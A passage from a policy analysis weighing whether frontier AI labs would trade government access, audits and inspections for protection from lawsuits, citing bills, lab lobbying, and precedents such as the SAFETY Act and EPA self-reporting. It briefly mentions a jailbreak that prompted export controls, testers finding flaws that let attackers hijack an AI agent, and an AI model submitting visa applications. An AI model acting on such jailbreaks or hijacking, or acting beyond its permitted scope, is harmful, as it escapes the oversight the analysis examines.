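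That leaves the private injury suits, which would cost OpenAI $300 million at a best guess. A law that removed all of them would reduce the company's expected bill by 9%. Ball's safe harbor would remove fewer, because it covers only harm to people other than users, and many of the plaintiffs are users or users' families. If suits over harm to other people made up a quarter of the $300 million, the saving would be $75 million, or about 2% of the bill. Even that estimate is too high, because a new safe harbor would probably apply only to harm that occurred after a lab was certified, so the suits already filed would continue.

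Protection is worth more against claims that nobody has filed yet. With the $2 billion estimated earlier for the small chance of mass claims, OpenAI's expected bill would rise to $5.4 billion, 43% of it from private injury claims. SB 813's presumption would have weakened such claims, but Ball's full safe harbor would still allow most of them if the injured people were users. His plan and SB 3444 would do more for a lab that feared a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars.

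Ball says lawmakers could extend certification to other harms, such as algorithmic bias, if they also protected certified labs from the matching legal claims. By the same logic, a state could have certifiers check a lab's treatment of children and its public statements about safety, and in return give up some consumer-protection penalties. That protection would apply to the $1.6 billion in state claims, which a legislature can waive without taking anything from an injured person. But attorneys general have just won at least $12.2 billion from Meta with the same kind of statute, and they would probably fight to keep it.

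### Bills that would make labs easier to sue

Protection is worth more to a lab that would face more liability without it, and several bills would increase that liability. In October 2026 Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, aimed at harm caused by AI agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

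The neighbour in the Alder case is such a third party. If the CLAIM Act raised Alder's chance of losing from one in four to three in four, the claim's expected cost would rise from $4 million to $12 million, and immunity from the claim would be worth three times as much.

Some Republicans also want more liability. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley called for holding companies responsible for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A civil claim of this kind could help a company in Hugging Face's position,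 which would struggle to recover purely financial losses under existing law.

Hawley also introduced the AI LEAD Act with Dick Durbin in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and state attorneys general sue in federal court. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a company that only deploys a system could ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent. That would concentrate claims on the labs, which usually have more money than the businesses using their models.

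Another draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would move AI regulation toward product liability. Despite its name, the draft is therefore in some tension with the White House framework, which warns against open-ended liability.

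The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has written model bills for legislators to adopt. One would apply a state's existing product liability rules to frontier models. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), published by the institute, explains that the bill would define the models as products and void contracts that shift a lab's liability to its business customers. Passing it would settle one of the main disputes in the cases against OpenAI in that state, though plaintiffs would still have to prove that a defect existed and caused their injury.

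The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes the other model bill, which would impose strict liability when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Victims could bring class actions without proving carelessness or a defect, and attorneys general could seek penalties. Developers that published a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. SB 3444, by contrast, would excuse careless developers from liability for many of the same disasters.

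The strict-liability bill could also cover more than single disasters, because it counts harm either per event or over any 12-month period. If families could show that a chatbot had caused 100 suicides in a year, they might be able to argue that the deaths together were a catastrophe, so they did not need to prove a defect in the chatbot. A lab would still dispute whether its model caused each death, but the bill could make many individual claims much cheaper to bring.

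None of these bills is known to have become law. A lab that expects Congress to do nothing has less reason to voluntarily give the government access in exchange for protection. Trahan's two bills would not rely on such a trade, because the FRONTIER Act would compel access and the CLAIM Act would add to the labs' liability.

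## Do the labs ask for protection, and what access do they give without it?

OpenAI has twice backed legal protection that a lab could have earned partly through access it was already giving. Anthropic has publicly opposed protection from lawsuits, and the protection it has sought from Congress is mainly against government orders to block its models. Both companies already let federal testers examine new models before release and promised in September 2026 to hire outside auditors, and neither got protection from lawsuits in return.

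### What the labs have lobbied for

OpenAI and Anthropic split most openly over Illinois's SB 3444, which would excuse a frontier developer from paying for the largest disasters unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill in the spring of 2026, arguing that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Weil told Munis that it offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

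Instead of publishing safety documents, a developer could also qualify for that protection by giving the federal government access to its model. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, the developer would sign an agreement allowing access for "research and evaluation" and file a certification with the Illinois attorney general. SB 3444 therefore offered protection in exchange for access. But OpenAI had already signed a similar agreement with federal testers in August 2024. If that agreement had qualified, people in Illinois would have lost claims against OpenAI in return for access that federal officials already had.

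OpenAI had proposed something similar to California a year earlier, in August 2025, when its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that developers who complied with federal or international frameworks should get a safe harbor from the state's AI rules. Those frameworks included the European Union's code of practice and agreements with CAISI, the federal testing body. The proposal would not have affected injury suits. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay criticizing the letter, calls the request regulatory arbitrage, which means shopping for the easiest set of rules. That criticism is fair for the CAISI option, since a testing agreement is much less demanding than a statute with penalties, but less fair for the European option, because the code requires more outside evaluation than California does.

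Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would add liability. Munis reports that it would make developers pay if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The bill would have cost OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, more. Anthropic was not risking much, because it doesn't allow children to use Claude and faces far fewer injury suits than OpenAI.

Anthropic had also accepted liability earlier. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophes. Anthropic asked for the bill to rely less on penalties before any harm occurs and more on holding companies responsible afterwards. It later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Newsom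 vetoed it. The opposition is weak evidence of how much the companies feared lawsuits, because the bill also imposed safety duties that they disliked. Google and Meta have no known public position on SB 3444.

Anthropic's own draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, is a better guide to what the company wants. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If his description is accurate, people injured by a model could still sue.

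The draft would instead protect labs from sudden government orders. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic had recently faced such an order. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic shut off access to them. A jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, prompted the controls. Masnick, of the blog Techdirt, reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about it.

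Money alone could explain why Anthropic cares more about such orders than about lawsuits. A month without sales would cost it more than 11 times the best guess for the claims pending against it.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Safety advocates disliked the draft for this reason, though a lab might like it. Cimino replied that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency but that the power to halt a model needs a safeguard against abuse. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on overriding state law.

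### What Bessent was objecting to

On 15 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). Representative Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, had asked what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent said the best way to guarantee safety was to make the creators "liable for what they build and generate", and he urged Congress not to consider a waiver.

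Bessent didn't say which request he meant. FedScoop mentions both OpenAI's support for SB 3444 and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Bessent seems to have meant the essay, since he told the committee that the labs wanted to slow down together but also wanted a waiver. Amodei had called for a slowdown days earlier, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported him.

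In his essay, Amodei asked for a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. The waiver would give relief from antitrust law, under which competitors who agree to slow down might be accused of collusion. It would not make it any harder for someone injured by Claude to sue Anthropic.

Bessent may have gotten the idea from David Sacks, a venture investor who advises President Trump on AI. According to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, Sacks responded to the essay by denying that the labs needed either a suspension of antitrust law or "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Amodei did want legally binding safety standards, but these would block lawsuits only if Congress also overrode tort law, and there is no sign that he asked for that.

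Bessent repeated the accusation on CNBC six days after the hearing. He imagined a lab whose employee warns of a 10% chance of extinction while the company asks the government to relieve it of liability. Pringle reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had recently put the risk of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. Bessent was therefore combining Hubinger's estimate with a request that Anthropic does not seem to have made.

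Bessent would have had a stronger case if he had named OpenAI, which had backed real protection from lawsuits five months earlier, though in an Illinois state bill and without linking it to a slowdown. Neither company is known to have answered him directly. Anthropic came closest to a reply in October, when Cimino said the company's draft bill would leave state liability law in place.

Bessent treated an exemption as a favor to the labs and did not discuss what the government might get in return. The first sign that the administration might see an exemption as something to trade came in November, when the task force recommended easing liability so that companies would disclose more.

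### Access the labs already give

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first federal testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements let government testers examine each company's major new models before and after release. Testers have sometimes had much more access than customers get. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that it had given American and British government testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without safeguards, and the scores its filters assigned to messages.

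Labs benefit from this testing. OpenAI reported in the same month that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A company might well want expert testers to find such problems before criminals do, even with no legal duty to let them in. The agreements give CAISI no power to stop a release.

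The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader but vaguer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord commits the companies to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

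Officials from the task force met the companies on 3 December and set the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January.

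Under the accord, auditors could therefore inspect a lot while the government learns little. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the reported deadlines are for hiring them, not for sharing findings with officials. An auditor that found a dangerous internal model might tell only the company's board.

Anthropic has offered more intrusive access. It plans to let embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, observe its work even if its rivals do not follow. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that the other parts of Amodei's plan for slowing down depend on the whole industry taking part. Anthropic appears to find it easier to grant access alone than to slow down alone, which makes sense because it could lose customers within weeks of falling behind.

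How much officials would learn from embedded evaluators depends on who picks them and whether they may report what they find. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to report imminent dangers, but it would let evaluators certify themselves and let labs choose their own evaluators. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator picked by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information inside it.

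OpenAI supports making outside verification mandatory, and in September Altman told Fortune that it would be "insane" not to have governments understand the technology and put guardrails around it. This suggests that OpenAI could accept outside inspectors if its competitors had to admit them too, though supporting a mandate does not itself give anyone access. A mandate removes one of the main drawbacks of giving access, that a lab spends time and exposes secrets while its competitors do not.

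### Europe's offer to labs that sign

The European Union has tried a small version of the trade. Its AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers an easier way to show that they comply. A lab that signs the safety chapter sends the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of its most capable models, and generally lets independent evaluators test those models. It must also report serious incidents quickly, for example within 2 days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and 10 days for a death.

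In return, the Commission mainly checks whether the lab keeps to the code, and may take the lab's commitments into account when setting a fine. Providers that don't sign have to explain how they comply by other means, and the Commission has warned that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. So one benefit of giving access under the code is a lower chance of having to give more. The code offers no protection from private lawsuits.

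OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral signed the code, though Google warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could harm Europe's competitiveness. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". That choice fits the pattern of the labs' legal exposure. The safety chapter gives officials a view of the models, but copyright commitments could affect claims worth billions of dollars, so a lab might sensibly find the first easier to accept.

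The list of signatories is weak evidence that a small reward can persuade labs to give access. The AI Act would require most of what a lab gives under the code anyway, in some form, and the Commission can fine providers that refuse to give it. Labs that signed were choosing between two ways of meeting a legal duty. An American lab could turn down Ball's certification without facing such a duty, so it would need a better reason to accept.

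### What free access says about the price

If a lab gives the government access without getting anything in return, the government does not need to offer protection from lawsuits to get it. The table shows whether labs do this for each form of access, from lightest to heaviest.

| Form of access | Given without protection from suits? | Why a lab might agree |
|---|---|---|
| Written reports | Yes | California and the EU require them |
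| Pre-release testing | Yes, by OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Testers find flaws, and refusing could anger officials |
| Outside audits | Six companies have promised them | The accord may delay tougher laws |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic plans them | It wants other labs to slow down and accept checks |
| Government inspectors on site, watching unreleased models | No known case | No known offer |

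The evidence that labs give access without liability protection is strongest for testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic have allowed under two presidents. A state that gave up its residents' claims in return for that kind of access would get something the labs already provide. The evidence is weaker for audits, because nobody will know how much the accord's auditors see until they have done some work.

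Giving the government access without legal protection in return is still a burden for the labs, and they may accept it to avoid tougher government action. The government showed in June that it could take a model off the market within days of its release. Basu notes that the accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a stricter system. Labs therefore have good reason to cooperate with or without immunity. If Congress limited the government's power to block models, as Anthropic's draft would, labs would be under less pressure and might give less access without protection.

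Voluntary access is also easy to withdraw. A lab that fell out with the administration could withhold its next model from CAISI or replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Protection that ended when the access did would give labs more reason not to withdraw, so it might make access more reliable even if it didn't expand it. But a law with penalties could do the same without taking anything from injured people. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would fine a lab up to $1 million a day.

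The labs' lobbying is weaker evidence of what they would give in return for protection than the access they already provide, because a company gives up little by supporting a bill. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 shows that it would like protection against claims from a disaster, which fits the estimate that protection is worth most against disasters a lab could survive. It does not show that OpenAI would open its internal systems to get that protection, because the bill did not require this. Anthropic also gave up little by opposing the bill. SB 3444 would not have affected the copyright claims that make up all of Anthropic's estimated liability, and opposing immunity helps its reputation as the careful lab.

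Anthropic is offering to host embedded evaluators without asking for relief from lawsuits, which is the best evidence on whether labs would give heavier access without protection. But a lab can choose evaluators it trusts and bind them to secrecy by contract. It would have less control over federal inspectors, who would also see its most valuable secrets. They might pass what they saw to the FTC, which is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, or write notes that a plaintiff could later demand.

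A lab might refuse that kind of inspection in exchange for any of the liability protections now proposed. Removing every private injury claim pending against OpenAI would cut its estimated bill by only 9%, and most of the proposals would remove less. No government is known to have proposed such a bargain, so no lab is known to have turned one down.

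## Have firms in other industries accepted oversight in return for protection?

Governments have offered companies in other industries legal protection in return for oversight, and many companies accepted when officials wanted little more than paperwork. There is no good example of companies opening their most sensitive work to inspectors for legal protection alone.

Only schemes that a company could turn down are useful evidence of whether firms will accept oversight in return for protection. Congress has limited liability for nuclear accidents, and federal law blocks many suits over approved medical devices, but a company needs a license to run a reactor and approval to sell a heart valve whether or not it wants the protection.

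### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 2001, companies that sold security products worried that victims would sue them if a product failed to stop the next attack. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits that liability for sellers whose technology the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed. "Technology" here includes guard services and stadium security plans.

The U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) sets out two levels of protection for sellers of anti-terrorism technology. Designation caps a seller's total liability for one attack at the amount of insurance the Department of Homeland Security requires it to carry. Certification adds a presumption that the seller is immune, which a victim can overcome only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the information the seller gave the department. At both levels, victims must sue in federal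 court and cannot collect punitive damages.

Suppose the department requires a guard company to carry $10 million of insurance, and its guards then miss a bomber who does $500 million of damage. The company would owe at most $10 million, paid by its insurer, if it had a designation, and probably nothing if it had a certificate. Victims could not sue the company's customers for the rest, because federal rules allow such claims only against the seller, as FindLaw's *Litigation management* shows.

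Applying is fairly cheap. The Department of Homeland Security's *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act* estimates that an application for designation takes 80 hours, or $8,000 at the department's assumed rate of $100 an hour. Some applicants spend far more, and NextGen Security, which installs security systems, needed two years, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Deep Dive on The SAFETY Act*. The White House budget office's *Detailed Information on the Science and Technology* (2008) describes at least three technical evaluations and two economic reviews of each application.

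That assessment counted 104 applications and 66 awards in 2006, and 170 applications and 84 awards in 2007. After 15 years the Department of Homeland Security had approved more than 1,000 technologies, HSToday reported, and it now expects about 130 applications for designation and 60 for renewal each year. The department's *Approved Technologies* lists recent awards to the Chicago Cubs' stadium, a company that trains explosive-detection dogs, and an AI system that spots guns on security cameras. A general-purpose chatbot would not qualify, because the act covers only technology designed, modified or bought specifically to prevent terrorism or limit its harm.

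MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel in the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, is the only company known to have raised the act as a defense in court, according to an account of its settlement on JD Supra. It sued survivors and asked judges to declare it immune because its security contractor had been approved under the act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018). But the act applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was terrorism, and the department had not done so, as ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* notes. MGM settled for $800 million before any court ruled on the defense. Insurers paid $751 million of that, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020), so ordinary insurance did far more for the company than the act did.

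No known study has measured whether the act brought more or better security to market. The 2008 assessment rated the program "effective", but it relied on counts of applications and awards, and the outside reviews it cites mostly examined how well the office processed them. Officials are supposed to consider whether a technology would probably go unused without protection, but a major league stadium would have guards and bag checks anyway. The law firm Venable argues, in *The SAFETY Act As Important a Tool as Ever* (2018), that applicants have to tighten their hiring, training and quality control to qualify. That is plausible, and it would mean that the review improved some existing security programs.

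### Ohio's defense for companies with good data security

Ohio requires even less. Its Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives a company that suffers a data breach an affirmative defense to tort claims that its security was inadequate. The company must prove that it had a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized standard. The Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) lists several qualifying standards, including federal security guidelines and, for the companies they cover, federal health care and banking rules. Jones Day's *Ohio adopts safe harbor for businesses* (2018) contrasts this approach with California's, which imposed new obligations and potential liabilities.

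Companies do not register for the defense, so no official count exists. No official evaluation is known either, and no company is known to have defeated a breach suit with the defense. Many companies that qualify would have followed the same standards anyway. A hospital, for example, must obey the federal health-privacy rules whether or not Ohio offers the defense.

The protection is also narrow. *Ohio Enacts Unique Safe Harbor to Reduce Data Breach Litigation Risks* notes that it doesn't cover claims for breach of contract or violations of a statute. Customers whose data leaks can often bring one of these claims. Companies may also find it hard to prove that they met the standards. Some of the standards have no certification process, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so a company might have to defend its security in court just after a breach has made that security look bad. California's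 failed SB 813 would have eased this problem for AI developers by certifying them in advance.

Several other states have since passed similar laws, according to Wilson Elser's *States enact safe harbor laws that provide affirmative defenses*. Their spread shows that legislators like the idea, which they can offer without spending money or hiring inspectors, but it isn't evidence that companies improved their security in response.

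### The EPA's discount for self-reporting

Since 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find and report their own violations. This is the closest precedent for the trade that President Trump's AI task force recommended in November.

An EPA penalty usually has two parts. One takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other punishes the seriousness of the violation. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the punitive part. If the only condition it misses is having found the violation through a systematic effort such as regular audits, the agency cuts that part by 75%. The company must generally report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, correct it within 60 days and prevent a repeat. It must also come forward before an inspection or a lawsuit exposes the problem, and violations that caused serious actual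 harm do not qualify. In return, the agency also agrees not to recommend criminal charges, and it does not routinely ask for internal audit reports.

By the EPA's count, about 670 organizations had reported violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. In the agency's survey of users, 88% said they would use the policy again. But the EPA regulates hundreds of thousands of facilities, and much of what companies reported was minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that self-reported violations more often involved missing or late reports, and less often involved emissions, than violations the agency had found itself.

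Simple arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose a company saved B dollars by breaking a rule and has a chance d of getting caught, in which case it would owe B plus a penalty of G dollars. Staying silent costs d × (B + G) on average, while reporting costs B, so reporting is cheaper only if d is greater than B / (B + G).

A factory that saved $200,000 by not installing a filter and faces $500,000 in punishment comes out ahead financially by reporting itself only if its chance of getting caught is above 29%. For a factory that saved $1,000 by not filing a form and faces $20,000 in punishment, the threshold is about 5%, and the EPA can waive repayment of a saving that small. These figures leave out the cost of fixing the problem, which gives the factory without a filter even more reason to stay silent.

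An AI lab would have the same reason to report what officials are likely to discover and to keep quiet about an internal model that nobody outside the lab can see. Anthropic did report its model's visa applications, but the State Department had already received them.

Research on the EPA policy also offers direct evidence that protection encourages firms to disclose violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, or if they had recently faced enforcement action. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves went on to comply better, and that regulators then inspected them less. Some of these facilities may already have been becoming more careful, but this is still better evidence of a change in conduct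 than there is for the other schemes.

### Maine's treatment guidelines

In 1992 Maine began a trial program meant to reduce malpractice suits and the unnecessary tests that doctors order for fear of being sued. Doctors in four specialties (anesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, and radiology) could join. Participants who were sued had an affirmative defense if they had followed one of 20 official guidelines, such as one on when an injured patient needs a neck X-ray. Patients could not use a doctor's departure from a guideline as proof of carelessness unless the doctor had raised the guideline first.

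About 80% of eligible doctors joined, which is unsurprising because joining took little effort, nobody inspected participants, and they had almost nothing to lose. But doctors are known to have raised the defense only once. Maine's Bureau of Insurance concluded that the trial had no measurable effect on claims, settlement costs or insurance premiums. The 20 guidelines covered only a small part of what doctors do, and many participants probably followed them already, because doctors in each specialty had helped write them.

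### Signing up and using the protection

| Scheme | What participants give | Sign-ups | Known use of the protection | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act | An application with evidence that the technology works | More than 1,000 approvals in 15 years | One attempt, which ended in a settlement | None known |
| Ohio | Nothing until someone sues | No count | No known win | None known |
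| EPA policy | A prompt report of each violation, and a correction | About 670 organizations by October 1999 | Each successful disclosure | Mostly minor violations, but better compliance afterwards |
| Maine | A form | About 80% of eligible doctors | Once | None on claims or premiums |

Protection can be valuable even if nobody invokes it in court, because an insurer may charge less or a plaintiff's lawyer may turn down a weak case. SecurityInfoWatch credits SAFETY Act certification with lower premiums, which benefit an approved seller every year, even if no attack occurs. Premiums did not change in Maine, so there is little sign of such a benefit there.

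Unlike the other policies, the EPA's rewards a company each time it discloses something. Disclosures under it are therefore a better test of whether protection changes behavior than the number of doctors who filled in a form in Maine. If a state's AI safe harbor required only documents that labs already publish, every large lab could join and the state would still learn very little.

### Would the same things attract AI labs?

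Companies seem to accept these offers more readily when a lawsuit or fine is a serious threat. Small companies submitted 101 of the 170 SAFETY Act applications in 2007, and a single suit after an attack could ruin one of them. Boeing and Bloomberg have also obtained approvals, so wealth does not put companies off cheap protection. The labs are more like Boeing than like the small applicants. The private injury suits pending against OpenAI would probably cost it a tiny fraction of its value, so protection from them is worth only a little trouble.

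A lab has more to fear from regulators, who forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that an active investigation would make labs more willing to disclose than a standing offer of leniency alone would. They also suggest that leniency and enforcement work together, so a government that gave up its power to punish would have less to offer.

Firms need less certainty about protection when getting it takes little effort. A company that reports a violation to the EPA can estimate its fine quite well, while a SAFETY Act seller cannot know whether the Secretary will call a future attack terrorism. Sellers apply anyway, probably because an uncertain benefit can still be worth 80 hours of work. A lab that had to open its internal systems would want more certainty, and the exception for gross negligence in Ball's safe harbor would leave the lab unsure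 whether it was protected.

Certification under the SAFETY Act avoids that uncertainty by making immunity depend mainly on whether the seller was honest with officials. A similar rule for AI would give labs a strong reason to be candid. But under it, a lab that told officials about a danger, won their approval and then caused a disaster might owe its victims nothing, however careless it had been.

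None of the four schemes placed inspectors inside a company, so none is a good test of intrusive access. Even Ball's annual audits would be more demanding than these schemes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends more demanding audits, in which outside experts could examine a model's internal workings and training, see how the company allocates computing power, read governance records and interview staff. The European Union's code of practice is also more demanding than the four schemes, but the labs that signed it had to comply with the AI Act anyway.

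A lab could easily afford an audit but might worry about losing secrets. A leaked training method could help rivals catch up, whereas a guard company's training manual is of little use to its competitors. The Department of Homeland Security promises to protect SAFETY Act applicants' trade secrets and can handle classified information. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar safeguards for AI, such as showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. These safeguards would lower the risk for a lab but not remove it.

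An approval can also go out of date. Recent SAFETY Act awards last about three to seven years, which is reasonable for a vehicle barrier but far too long for an AI model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, with continuous monitoring between deeper reviews. Under that system, a lab would have to keep giving access for as long as it wanted protection, whereas a SAFETY Act seller puts in most of its effort when it applies.

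Demand from customers probably explains much of the SAFETY Act's popularity. A stadium that hires approved guards also gains protection, because victims of a terrorist attack can sue only the seller over the guards' failure. MGM's contractor displayed its approval prominently on its website, and NextGen's president said the award "really set us apart from everyone". Factories have no comparable customers asking them to report their violations to the EPA, and doctors have none asking them to join a trial of guidelines.

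Some of the labs' business customers also worry about liability, such as hospitals whose insurers have begun to exclude claims over generative AI. A certificate that shielded those customers too would make a model much easier to sell, but people injured by a certified model might then have nobody to sue. Governments could create demand for audits without taking away anyone's right to sue. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public agencies make audits a condition of buying AI, with stricter requirements in health and defense, and require suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

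Customer demand for certificates would have less effect on a lab whose model is clearly the best available, because customers may buy it without one. That could change quickly if one leading lab obtained a certificate and large buyers began to ask the others for theirs.

The small number of labs also makes voluntary schemes riskier. The EPA can learn a lot from 670 organizations even if most companies ignore its offer, but if one of the handful of frontier developers refuses, officials could miss the most dangerous model. Maine's legislature partly addressed this problem by having its trial take effect in a specialty only if at least half of the doctors in it joined. An AI statute could likewise withhold protection from every lab until most of the largest had agreed to inspections. That would reassure a lab that its main rivals were accepting the same burden, but it would let a few reluctant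 companies block the arrangement for everyone.

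## When would protection be worth more to a lab than the access costs it?

None of the protections proposed so far would give Anthropic much financial reason to open its internal systems, because its estimated liability is all for copyright, which none of those protections is known to cover. OpenAI has more to gain, but mainly from protection against many injury claims that nobody has filed yet. A better offer might persuade either company if the access didn't slow its releases or expose its secrets.

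### The participation condition

A lab will accept a voluntary bargain only if it expects to end up better off than by refusing. Over a fixed period, here one year, the condition is:

r₁E₁ + r₂E₂ + … + rₙEₙ + V > A

- n is the number of kinds of claim the lab faces, such as injuries, state penalties and copyright.
- E is the lab's expected payment on one kind of claim, including the cost of defending it. E₁ might be injuries and E₂ state penalties.
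- r is the share of that payment that the protection removes. It is 0 for a claim the protection doesn't cover and 1 for one it removes completely.
- V is the value to the lab of greater certainty, apart from the lower payments.
- A is the cost of the access beyond what the lab already gives. It includes delayed releases, staff time, the risk of leaked secrets, and any lawsuits that become harder to defend because of what inspectors write down.

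Labs already let federal testers examine new models, so more of the same testing would add little to A. Inspectors who watched internal systems would add much more.

V is the hardest term to estimate. Ball treats legal uncertainty as a serious problem in itself, because judges and juries with no particular expertise could write the first real standards for AI. He thinks one bad ruling could set the American industry back by far more than a month. He also points to the 1980s, when unpredictable lawsuits made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for vaccine makers, day-care providers and others.

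If investors value a lab less because they expect it to lose lawsuits, part of that discount is already in E, so adding the full discount would count some of the benefit twice. A new safe harbor would also create its own uncertainty until courts had interpreted its exceptions.

### Three bargains in numbers

Suppose the hypothetical lab Alder has grown to Anthropic's size, with revenue of about $17 billion a quarter and a valuation of $1.75 trillion. The other figures here are illustrative, and V is zero throughout.

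Alder takes in about $1.3 billion a week. If an inspection delays a release for a week and the delay affects a tenth of revenue, Alder loses $130 million in sales. Its lost profit would be smaller, because it would save the cost of running the model and some customers would buy later. The loss could be larger if customers switched to a rival and stayed.

Leaked secrets could cost a lab more than delays. If a leaked training method cut Alder's value by 1%, shareholders would lose $17.5 billion. The table's last two columns show how much delay, or how much extra risk of such a leak, would cancel the value of the protection if the access had no other cost.

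| Situation | Expected claims | Share removed | Value of protection | Break-even delay per year | Break-even chance of a leak per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against misuse suits | $500 million | Half | $250 million | 1.9 weeks | 1.4% |
| Likely mass settlement | $5 billion | Four-fifths | $4 billion | 31 weeks | 23% |
| New strict-liability law | $1.5 billion | Half | $750 million | 5.8 weeks | 4.3% |

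For a lab that made four major releases a year, protection against misuse suits alone would make up for a delay of about three days to each. If the government took the full 30 days that the June 2026 order allows for testing, delaying even one release would cost Alder about $560 million, more than twice what the protection is worth. Annual audits of the kind Ball proposes might not delay any release, so Alder's decision would depend mostly on whether it trusted the auditors with its secrets.

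In the mass settlement scenario, thousands of users have sued and Alder sees an even chance of paying them $10 billion. Protection would then be worth more to Alder than almost any plausible form of access would cost it. If access cost $1 billion, Alder would accept the trade as long as it put the chance of the settlement above 12.5%.

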